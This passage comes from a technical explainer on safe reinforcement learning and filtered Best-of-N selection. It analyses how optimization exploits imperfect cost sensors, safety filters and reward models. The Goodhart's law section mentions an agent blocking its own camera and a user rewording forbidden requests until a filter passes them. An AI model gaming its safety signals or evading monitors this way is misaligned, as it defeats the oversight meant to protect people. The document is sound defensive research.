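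The guarantee also covers only the measured cost. Suppose the sensor registers 60 percent of violations. The policy with a true cost of 40 now has a measured cost of 24, which is within the budget of 25, so the update that should have raised the multiplier to 1.25 lowers it to 0.45. The multiplier stops rising when the measured cost comes down to 25, which corresponds to a true cost of $25/0.6$, or about 42. The training log looks normal because the multiplier has settled and the measured cost is exactly on budget.

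### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which dates from 2017, tries to keep the policy within budget throughout training. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and measure its average cost.
2. Use the same episodes to estimate how making each action more or less likely would change the reward and the cost. A cost critic, a learned estimate of the future cost of an action, supplies the second estimate.
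3. Among policies close to the current one, choose the one with the greatest estimated gain in reward whose estimated cost is within budget.
4. If there is no such policy, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as far as possible.

The budget condition in the third step is

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,$$

where $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy would. The estimate comes from states that the old policy visited, so it is reliable only for a new policy that behaves much like the old one. This is why the method limits the size of each update. The limit, $\varphi$, applies to the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and researchers call the policies inside it the trust region.

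The guarantee allows for the error that remains. After an update, the expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average value of $A_c$, ignoring its sign, that the new policy has in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varphi=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the policy could be 14 over budget. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it could be 140 over, but when a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The bound explains why small updates are safer, but it's usually too loose to tell an engineer how far over budget a particular robot will go.

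Wagner and colleagues tested both approaches with a budget of zero, in simulations that gave the robots perfect sensors. They compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten existing ones. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the average reward, with the reward counted as zero in any episode that had a violation. In Car Circle, a car must drive around a circle without leaving a permitted region, and in Point Goal, a simple robot must reach goals among many hazards.

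| Method | Car Circle: no violation | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: no violation | Point Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |

With a budget of zero, the measured cost is never below budget, so a Lagrangian multiplier can never decrease. The result depends heavily on its initial value. If it starts low, the policy may stay unsafe, and if it starts high, the policy may never learn the task.

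CPO was the safest of the four on Point Goal, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a small example. An agent can enter a second state that holds a reward, where one action risks a violation and another is harmless. The best policy is to enter and take the harmless action, but an agent that still sometimes picks the risky action can reduce violations by staying out. CPO's fourth update favors staying out, and no later update makes the agent more likely to enter.

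SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only part of the greatest possible reduction in cost, 75 percent in these experiments, which leaves some room to improve the reward. About a third of Point Goal episodes still had a violation. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noise from limited samples limit the performance of all the methods, and they recommend adding a safeguard when the system is in use.

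### Shields

A shield is a safeguard that predicts what would follow from each action the policy proposes. If the predicted outcome would break the constraint, the shield takes an action from a backup policy instead. The backup can be very simple, such as braking to a stop, because it needs to be safe but doesn't need to do the task.

In the version that Wagener and colleagues call SAILR, the shield estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state in two cases. In the first, the robot takes the proposed action and the backup controls it from then on. In the second, the backup takes over immediately. If the first chance exceeds the second by more than a threshold, the backup takes over. For example, with a threshold of 5 percentage points, the backup takes over if the chance is 8 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

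Each of these interventions also enters the policy's training data as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so the policy learns to avoid proposing actions that trigger the shield. Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy, running without the shield, is about as safe as the backup. Any extra risk is at most the gap between the score reached in training and the best possible score.

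Shielding can reduce reward because the policy never explores what lies beyond an intervention. The loss can be as large as $2P/(1-\gamma)$ plus the same training shortfall, where $P$ is the chance that the best policy would trigger the shield at some point. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the highest possible discounted total is 100. If the best policy had a 10 percent chance of triggering the shield, the first term alone would allow a loss of 20.

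A shield also has to act early enough for the backup to work. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a body that starts 1.60 units from an obstacle and can slow down by at most 1.2 units of speed per step. At speed $s$, it needs a distance of $s^2/(2\times1.2)$ to stop. The body got around the obstacle at a speed of 1.4, where the stopping distance is 0.82, but clipped it at a speed of 2.0, where the stopping distance is 1.67. The experiment had no shield, but one that waited until the obstacle was 1.60 units away would have acted too late for the faster body.

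SAILR's guarantee assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe. In a simulator they do, but on a real robot the labels come from sensors, such as a bumper or a camera with a classifier. For a Roomba, the obvious backup behavior is to stop and reverse away from whatever it has hit. If the only bumper is at the front, collisions while reversing go undetected, so reversing is recorded as safe. The shield would then switch to reversing to prevent collisions, even though reversing causes them.

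### Errors in the estimate of the cost

In all three methods, the program may incorrectly predict the cost the sensor will record, or the sensor may incorrectly record what happened. Better training can reduce only the prediction error.

Cost critics tend to underestimate cost, and Gao and colleagues blame this for many of the violations during training. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, training moves it toward actions with a low estimated cost. Some of those actions do have a low cost, but for others the estimate is too low. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic then uses these low estimates to estimate the cost of earlier actions, so the error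 spreads backwards through the episode.

Gao and colleagues checked the critic's accuracy by comparing its cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low in both CPO and PID Lagrangian training. The policy can then choose a high-reward action that breaks the constraint because the action's estimated cost is within the limit.

MICE keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. It raises the estimated cost of any state that resembles its ten closest matches in the memory, and adjusts the size of this increase as the critic's error changes. The method greatly reduced violations while keeping rewards close to those of existing methods, and on four tasks with a speed limit it stayed within budget throughout training. A fixed increase didn't work as well. Adding 5 everywhere led to more violations than adding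 3, so the improvement depended on raising the estimate for the right states.

Errors of this size can persist even in a method that does well on benchmarks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, so the robot never has to try anything dangerous during training. The policy generates 16 candidate actions at each step. A *hazard critic* predicts the worst violation that will follow each action and rejects the actions it classifies as unsafe. The robot then takes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward. If the critic rejects all 16, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

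Keswani and colleagues then checked the critic against what happened later in each episode. They counted a step as unsafe if any violation occurred at that step or afterwards.

| Task | Unsafe steps the critic passed | Safe steps the critic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, straight run | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Car, circle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | No violations occurred | 20.3% |
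| Four-legged robot, speed limit | No violations occurred | 9.2% |

The drone and the circling four-legged robot still met the benchmark's standard, with average costs of about 2.9 and 3.8 against a limit of 5. Average cost can stay within the limit even when the critic, which checks individual actions, lets through about a quarter of the dangerous ones. The percentages aren't entirely due to the critic's errors, since a safe action can come before a violation that the policy causes much later. Because the robot takes the highest-reward candidate that passes the check, selection can also make the critic's mistakes more common among the actions the robot carries out.

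In both studies, the correct answer came from the simulator's own cost. Gao and colleagues say their costs were noise-free and that real ones may not be. For noisy costs, they suggest storing a state in the memory when its expected future cost is high, so that one stray reading matters less. This would help with random errors, but not with a Roomba that hits furniture in reverse, because a collision that the sensor never records can't get into the memory or raise the expected cost.

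### Errors in the signal itself

Even unlimited training data and an ideal algorithm would not make up for violations the sensor misses. Gao and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem where the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, their critic's estimate converges to the correct value for the recorded cost, not the true cost. With the sensor that registers 60 percent of violations, an ideal Lagrangian method with a perfect critic would end at the same true cost of about 42, only faster and with less variation.

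Correcting a critic that overestimates costs can raise the true cost. Such a critic might keep the policy at a measured cost of 15 and a true cost of 25, the level the designers wanted. Correcting it would let the policy use the rest of its measured budget, and the true cost would rise to about 42.

The 1,000-episode comparison that exposed the critic's bias wouldn't reveal this problem either. It compares predicted cost with recorded cost, and the two can agree perfectly if the sensor misses the same violations every time. Detecting the problem requires comparing the record with an independent measurement of the behavior, one not used in training or selection.

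Random errors in the signal have a different effect from a blind spot. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested a planner that had to reach a goal without touching a round obstacle or leaving a square workspace. The planner generates many possible action sequences and uses an internal model to predict where each one leads. It filters them by safety margin, the distance between the path and the obstacle or workspace edge, and then generates new sequences similar to the best ones. The experiment compared six versions, each run five times. A negative distance in the table means the path crossed the boundary.

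| Version | Closest distance to goal | Closest distance to obstacle | Closest distance to workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Exact margins and exact model | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Margins learned by a network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Same network, trained on half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact margins with random noise added | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
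| Exact margins, wrong model of speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

With noisy margins, the planner stayed far from everything and never reached the goal, probably because a path's margin is the margin at its worst step, so a single low reading can make a safe path look unsafe. In the last version, the margins were exact but the planner's internal model had a speed error of 80 percent. The planner chose safe paths but followed different ones, and it violated a constraint in three of the five runs. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the planner becomes too cautious when the margins are wrong and too confident that it is safe when its model of motion is wrong.

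That conclusion fits the errors tested, but it's too general. The added noise was as likely to lower a margin as to raise it, and the half-trained network happened to underestimate margins in places missing from its training data. None of the versions had a sensor that reported plenty of room where there was none. Such a reading would not have made the planner cautious.

Results were more mixed on a harder task in the same study. The planner had to push a block along a lane with an obstacle in it, giving priority to progress, then to the obstacle constraint, then to the lane constraint. With exact information, it violated the obstacle constraint on 0.5 percent of steps. When it had to predict both the motion and the violations from camera images, the figure rose to 10.4 percent. When the lane constraint was ranked above the obstacle constraint, however, lane violations fell from 10.3 to 3.2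 percent. Both the margins and the model of motion were imperfect here, so it is unclear from these figures which was responsible.

### Safety while the system is still learning

To limit the damage a robot does during training, engineers can start it with a cautious policy and let it experiment only when that policy could still keep the episode within its safety budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SOOPER. The cautious policy can come from old recordings or from training in a simulator.

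Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the forecast cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the robot switches to the cautious policy without taking the action. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 15, the robot may take an action with a forecast of 8, for a total of 23, but not one with a forecast of 12, for a total of 27.

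The robot learns a model of how its actions change the world, and the program makes its forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever that model is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the robot can try more. The robot does most of its learning inside the model, where a simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. This gives the robot a reason to find actions that earn more reward without triggering the takeover.

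Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. This guarantee is much stronger than the Lagrangian method's, but it requires a safe starting policy, an environment that changes smoothly from one state to the next, and a model whose uncertainty range includes the true values. They also tested the method on a physical robot.

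The uncertainty penalty covers what the robot doesn't know about motion, but the proof assumes the cost signal is accurate. If the sensor registers only 60 percent of violations, a recorded cost of 15 means a true cost of 25, so the robot has used up its budget before the takeover rule reacts. If the forecast of a further 8 comes from the same signal, the true total will be about 38, and the program still lets the robot continue.

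The same problem affects reports of safety during training, since a claim such as "no violations during training" is usually based on the signal that training used. On a real robot, a shield can make this record look better than it should, because it prevents only the violations that the robot's perception system detects.

Careful exploration also produces few examples of what the robot must avoid. Keswani and colleagues retrained their policy on only the 20 percent of recordings with the least constraint violation. The retrained policy stayed within the limit on all three tasks but performed much worse on two. On a scale where 1 is the best episode in the original recordings, a hopping robot's score fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and a four-legged robot's from 0.81 to 0.46. The recordings they kept still contained some violations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a hazard critic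 is trained on none.

### Allowing for honest sensor error

Some sensor errors have a known limit and don't depend on the policy's objective. For example, a range finder may be accurate to within 30 centimeters. Engineers can allow for such errors by giving up some performance.

The simplest way to allow for sensor error is a safety margin. If a sensor misses 40 percent of violations at random, a budget of 15 measured violations allows an average of 25 actual ones. If a distance reading may be off by 30 centimeters, the designers can treat everything within 30 centimeters of an obstacle as forbidden. But the margin can close off the only route. A robot 50 centimeters wide has 20 centimeters to spare on each side of a 90-centimeter doorway, so with this margin it will never go through and will stop short of the goal, as the planner with noisy margins did.

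A fixed margin also ignores speed. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function of the state that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region, together with a rule that limits how fast its value may fall. For a robot driving toward a wall, the function can simply be the distance $x$. The rule is then

$$v\le\alpha x,$$

where $v$ is the speed toward the wall and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 meters per second when it is 2 meters away, but only at 0.5 when it is half a meter away. It slows down as it approaches, and if it can change speed quickly enough to follow the rule, it never hits the wall.

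This guarantee needs the true distance, but the robot has only a measurement, $\hat x$. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Dean, Taylor and colleagues make the rule stricter to allow for the difference. If the measurement is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the robot can follow the rule

$$v\le\alpha(\hat x-\varepsilon).$$

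The true distance is at least $\hat x-\varepsilon$, so any speed that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. With an error of up to 30 centimeters and a measured distance of 2 meters, the speed limit drops from 2 to 1.7 meters per second. The robot stops when the measured distance reaches 30 centimeters, though the wall may still be 60 centimeters away. In more complicated systems, the allowance for error can also grow with the strength of the control command, because an error in the estimated state can change what a command does.

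Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. Cosner and colleagues followed up in 2021 by using it on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. The method needs a mathematical model of how the machine moves, which is available for a Segway but not for many systems trained by trial and error.

Another approach is to train the policy with faulty observations so that it learns to behave safely despite them. Liu, Guo and colleagues studied this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2023). They found that policies that met their constraints with accurate observations could break them after small, carefully chosen changes to those observations. One attack chose changes to maximize constraint violations, and another chose changes to maximize reward. The second attack also made policies unsafe, since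 forbidden behavior usually earns extra reward. It kept the reward high, so monitoring the reward would not reveal the problem.

Their remedy was to train the policy while an attack altered its observations. The policy had to satisfy the constraint even under the worst changes the attack could find within a set limit. This training takes more computation, and the resulting policy usually gets less reward when there is no attack.

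Newer methods apply the same worst-case thinking to their estimates. Keswani and colleagues train two hazard critics and use the higher of the two predictions, and Wendl and colleagues penalize the robot for uncertainty about what its actions will do. But all three approaches leave the cost signal unchanged. In the 2023 experiments, the attack altered the policy's observations while the cost still came from the simulator's true state, so the policy learned to cope with faulty observations using an error-free cost signal.

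All of these protections depend on knowing how wrong the sensor can be. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 works only if the sensor keeps missing 40 percent of violations. If the policy shifts toward violations that the sensor misses 70 percent of the time, a measured cost of 15 means a true cost of 50. Barrier functions and training against attacks are more robust because they allow for the worst sensor error within an assumed limit, not just the average error. They still fail if the policy reaches a state where the error exceeds that limit.

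Engineers usually find that limit by checking the sensor in situations the system has already been in. An error limit measured while the Roomba was driving forwards doesn't apply once it learns to reverse.

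## How search turns rare sensor errors into frequent violations

A sensor's error rate on ordinary behavior can be a poor guide to how often violations will occur, even if the sensor and the policy never change. Generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is enough to cause this. Wachi and colleagues analyzed a chatbot version of this procedure, called constrained Best-of-N, in August 2026. The program samples $N$ responses independently, a safety model filters them, and a reward model ranks the rest. If the filter rejects every response, the program returns nothing.

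Safety hacking occurs when the returned response is a missed violation. *Contamination* is the share of missed violations among the responses that pass the filter. *Amplification* is the extra risk that comes from choosing by score instead of at random. Generating more responses leaves contamination the same but can greatly increase amplification.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose 1 percent of all sampled responses are missed violations, and the reward model scores every one of them above every safe response. The program then returns a violation whenever the batch contains at least one. A single sample has a 0.99 chance of being something else, so the chance of returning a violation is

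$$1-0.99^{N}.$$

| Missed violations per sample | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Cutting a filter's missed violations to a tenth only delays the problem, because the program reaches the same risk after about ten times as many samples.

Usually some safe responses also score highly. To allow for this, pick any score $t$. Let $s(t)$ be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $v(t)$ be the same chance for a missed violation. The program must return a violation if at least one violation in the batch scores above $t$ and no safe response does. The chance that no safe response scores above $t$ is $(1-s(t))^N$. This includes batches where nothing that passes the filter scores above $t$, which have probability $(1-s(t)-v(t))^N$.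 Subtracting them gives

$$P(\text{violation})\;\ge\;(1-s(t))^{N}-(1-s(t)-v(t))^{N}.$$

The bound holds for every $t$, so an engineer can use whichever value makes it highest. With $v=0.01$ and $s=0.001$, the chance of a violation at $N=100$ is at least $0.905-0.331$, or about 0.57. At $N=1{,}000$, the same $t$ gives a lower bound of only 0.37, because the batch probably also contains a safe response above $t$. Whether the search returns a violation then depends on how common violations and safe responses are at still higher scores. If violations outnumber safe responses by a larger and larger factor as the score rises, the chance of returning a violation approaches certainty as $N$ grows.

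A similar argument gives an upper bound, because the program can't return a violation if a safe response scores above $t$ and no violation does. If $s=0.01$ and $v=0.0001$, the risk at $N=500$ is at most about 5.5 percent, however many violations score lower.

### Why average accuracy doesn't settle the matter

A filter and a reward model can each be almost perfect on average and still let a search return a violation. Suppose a language model gives a safe response 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives a violation that the filter misses. The filter classifies 99.99 percent of responses correctly. Suppose also that the reward model's only error is to score the violation too high, by an arbitrarily small amount that is still enough to rank it first. A program that samples 30,000 responses and returns the highest-scoring one will return the violation with probability 0.95. Few chatbots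 would sample that many responses, but a program that searches for useful biological sequences might.

Search picks the outputs with the highest scores, so how often it picks a violation depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for safe outputs and missed violations. Wachi and colleagues showed this in a simulation where 39 percent of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1 percent were violations that the filter missed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60 percent. Safe outputs had a true reward of 0.8 and missed violations had 0.2. The reward model's random errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for missed violations.

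A typical violation therefore scored far below a typical safe output. But in a batch of 8,192, the best of about 82 missed violations scores around 2.6, while the best of about 3,200 safe outputs scores around 1.5. As $N$ rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of violations among the returned outputs rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. When the program instead chose at random among the outputs that passed, the share of violations stayed near the contamination rate of 1 in 40.

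The next table shows how the result depended on the errors for violations. The filter was equally accurate in every row.

| Standard deviation of score errors for violations | Violation rate at N = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 0.2, the same as for safe outputs | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.697 |
| 1.0 | 0.9996 |
| 1.2 | 0.9998 |

In the first row, the rate fell to zero by $N=32$, so a longer search made the system safer. The other rows may be more realistic, because outputs that get past a filter are often unusual, and learned reward models tend to be less reliable on unusual inputs.

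### Filtering without ranking

If a program only filters its outputs and doesn't rank them, a slightly wrong filter does little damage. Patel and Damiano (2026), in *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, prove this for models that infer a hidden sequence, such as a person's activities at home, from noisy observations. The engineer supplies a set $\chi$ of sequences that the rules allow, but the correct set is $\chi^*$. Restricting the model's probabilities to $\chi$ instead of $\chi^*$ changes them by

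$$1-\frac{\mu(\chi\cap\chi^*)}{\max\{\mu(\chi),\,\mu(\chi^*)\}},$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a set before any restriction. This number is the largest change in the probability of any event.

The formula also applies to the simulation above. The filter passes 40 percent of all outputs, including 39 percent that are truly safe, so the change is $1-0.39/0.40=0.025$, which equals the violation rate when the program chooses at random. The rest of the rise, from 2.5 percent to 99.96 percent, comes from ranking.

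The theorem provides no useful guarantee when the supplied rule is badly wrong. In one experiment, Patel and Damiano swapped two activities in a rule about their order. Every sequence the program returned obeyed the supplied rule, and none obeyed the correct one. No sequence obeyed both rules, so the formula gives 1, the largest possible change. Yet accuracy at individual time steps fell only from 98.1 to 92.8 percent, so an engineer who checked the supplied rule and the average accuracy could have missed the mistake.

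Without the ordering rules, 99.3 percent of the sequences the program returned still obeyed them. This program, too, returned the highest-scoring candidate, so maximizing a score doesn't always exploit a gap in the rules. The score was the probability under a model fitted to sequences that followed the rules, and sequences that broke them rarely scored highest.

### The language-model experiment

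Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard filtered them, and the reward model Beaver ranked those that passed. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behavior, then judged whether the chosen response was safe. Its judgment was independent because it had played no part in the selection.

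Among prompts with at least one response that passed the filter, the violation rate rose from 9.1 percent with one sample to 13.4 percent with 256. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, while keeping the same responses, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, lowered the rate with 256 samples to 6.8 percent.

A program can return a violation because no safe response passed the filter, or because a violation outscored every safe response that did. The table separates these cases. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

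| | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A violation outscored the safe responses | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

More samples nearly eliminated the first case, because most batches of 256 contained at least one safe response that passed. The difference between the reward models comes entirely from the second case. Beaver gave more of its very highest scores to violations, whereas Skywork gave more of them to safe responses. So we can't infer the violation rate of the whole system from tests of the filter alone. A company could also make its chatbot less safe by upgrading the reward model without changing the filter.

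The increase with Beaver was much smaller than in the simulation. The prompts were also deliberately harmful, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer violations. HarmBench's classifier makes mistakes too, and some of the recorded violations may be safe responses. The violation rate also rose with a second filter, ShieldGemma. With ShieldGemma and Beaver, it went from 12.1 to 14.8 percent, and the share due to ranking rose from zero to 13.8 percent. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, rated the chosen responses for safety and usefulness. With Llama Guard and Beaver, these ratings fell as $N$ grew, even though Beaver's scores rose.

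Skywork's result is reassuring only up to 256 samples. At larger $N$ the program picks from higher scores, where violations might again have the advantage. An engineer can check for this by having people label the highest-scoring responses that pass the filter. Labeling random responses is much less useful. If the program will choose from 1,000 responses, the relevant ones are roughly the top 0.1 percent, and 1,000 random responses would include about one of them.

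### When acceptable outputs are rare

Search can also concentrate errors without a reward model. Suppose a program keeps sampling until something passes a check and then returns it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes this kind of search for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a sample is correct with probability $p$, and the check accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

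$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

If a check accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, and 5 percent of samples are correct, then 83 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If only 0.1 percent of samples are correct, that share falls to 8 percent. Further sampling can't raise it, because each new accepted answer is just as likely to be wrong as the last. Small searches are much safer because, compared with a check that never accepts a wrong answer, this one lowers the success rate by at most $N\times f$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers the check accepts. For ten samples, that is 10 percentage points.

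*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same effect in mathematics problems. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in 1,000. If one attempt in ten passes, about 1 percent of the passing answers are wrong, but if one attempt in 500 passes, about half are. Human experts who rechecked passing answers found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. Language models used as judges underestimated that share.

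The same safety filter is therefore less trustworthy on a request that has few acceptable answers. Raising the filter's threshold rejects more violations but also more acceptable outputs, so it reduces contamination only if it removes a larger share of the violations than of the acceptable outputs.

Running the filter several times on the same output and taking a majority vote has a similar weakness. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it makes the filter more likely to pass a dangerous output that it already misjudges more than half the time. If the filter passes a dangerous output 10 percent of the time, a majority of nine runs will pass it only about once in 1,000 tries. But if the filter passes it 70 percent of the time, the majority will pass it 90 percent of the time.

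### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These failures are all cases of Goodhart's law, but they have different causes and need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. The table gives an example of each for a sensor-based constraint.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on a noisy measurement also selects for lucky noise | A robot takes the fastest route whose measured width is at least 60 cm, and the route is really 50 cm wide |
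| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions where the measurement no longer tracks the real quantity | A drone must avoid strong winds but gains speed from tailwinds, and its wind gauge reads too low in a storm |
| Causal | The system's own action breaks the link between the behavior and the measurement | A Roomba reverses, so its collisions no longer press the front bumper |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal works against the measurement | A user rewords a forbidden request until the filter passes the response |

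The regressional form is unavoidable whenever a measurement is inexact, but it's the mildest form. The route with the largest measured width is probably narrower than measured, but it's still more likely than the others to be wide enough. Engineers can compensate with a safety margin. The simulation with equal score errors was an example of this form, and more search improved its results.

In the extremal form, more search can lead to more violations. The wind gauge in Manheim and Garrabrant's example may be accurate in every wind the engineers tested. The policy encounters the error because the gauge fails in the places with the most useful tailwinds. The simulation with unequal errors is similar because safe outputs receive nearly all of the ordinary scores but hardly any of the extreme ones.

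Causal failures can arise even if the measurement was accurate in all the earlier data. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that contain no more information. A safety classifier could similarly learn to score answers with warnings as safe, if most safe answers in its training data happened to include one.

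The adversarial form also covers an agent that interferes with its own sensor, for example by blocking a camera. The 2022 experiments weren't expected to capture this, because the models were too weak to carry out such strategies.

The forms often occur together, and the boundaries between them aren't sharp. One could also call the reversing Roomba an extremal failure, since the bumper was reliable only while the robot drove forwards. Distinguishing the forms is useful mainly for choosing a remedy. Reducing search helps most with the extremal form, because it keeps the system closer to conditions in which people have checked the sensor. It helps much less against a user who can keep trying new requests.

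### Stopping the search early

The simplest remedy is to keep $N$ small. Choosing the best of $N$ samples can't multiply the probability of any output by more than $N$. If 0.1 percent of samples are violations the sensor misses, a program that picks from 100 samples will return one of these violations at most 10 percent of the time, however badly the reward model ranks them.

But a small search also misses good outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. As selection by a flawed score becomes stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. The best stopping point is therefore in between, but finding it requires the true reward, which designers usually can't measure.

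*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this decline is a general risk. Picking the best of $N$ answers can work well with the right $N$, but performance gets worse once $N$ passes a critical point. In tests on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the program sampled more answers.

Limiting search also does not protect against an error that is easy to reach. The five-output example includes a second flawed score and a restricted method that stands in for changing a model's prompt. With that score, even the restricted method ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a measured reward of 0.87, because the error was close to the model's ordinary behavior.

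### Coverage control

Another remedy lets the program sample as much as it likes but limits how far its choices may depart from a random choice among the outputs that pass. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under that random choice, and $\pi(y)$ its probability after selection. The *coverage coefficient* is

$$C=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The coefficient $C$ equals 1 if selection changes nothing and grows as the choices concentrate on fewer outputs. Choosing the best of $N$ passing outputs, with no ties, gives $C=N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. A coefficient of 4 therefore means that selection is about as strong as taking the best of seven or eight passing outputs.

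Wachi and colleagues prove that if the contamination is $\kappa$, the violation rate after selection is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With 1 percent contamination and a coefficient of 4, this limit is $0.01+\sqrt{3\times0.01\times0.99}$, or about 18.2 percent. It is the same whether the program samples ten outputs or a million. The limit is reached in the worst case, when selection makes every missed violation 18 times as likely and every safe output slightly less likely.

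Their method for keeping the coefficient low is constrained pessimistic sampling. It first caps extreme reward scores, then gives each passing output the weight

$$w=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the capped score. The program sets $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 1, and then picks an output at random in proportion to the weights. The designer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value makes the choice more random.

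For example, suppose four responses pass with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If $\beta$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 2/3, and the program picks them with probabilities of 0, 8, 33 and 58 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it always picks the response that scored 3, just as ordinary maximization would.

No weight can exceed $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest capped scores. The coverage coefficient therefore can't exceed this number either. With $R=3$ and $\beta=1$, no output becomes more than four times as likely, so 1 percent contamination leads to at most 4 percent violations. This is much lower than the general theorem's limit of 18 percent because the weight of each output is limited here, rather than only an average.

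In the simulation, the method kept the violation rate between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every $N$ when $\beta$ was 1. At $N=8{,}192$, the rate was 4.2 percent with $\beta=0.1$ and 15.2 percent with $\beta=0.02$.

The drawback is that the program often passes over the response with the highest score. In the simulation this did almost no harm, because at large $N$ that response was usually a violation. With a good reward model, it can make the system worse in every respect. In the language-model experiment with Skywork, pessimistic sampling returned violations 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for plain maximization, because it chose fewer of the high-scoring responses that were safe.

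Huang and colleagues had earlier developed a similar method for reward models without a safety filter. They proved that its performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the idea to agents that act over many steps. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a known correlation $\rho$ in the situations that a trusted policy visits. The new policy's true reward then exceeds the trusted policy's by at least

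$$\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{(C-1)-m^2},$$

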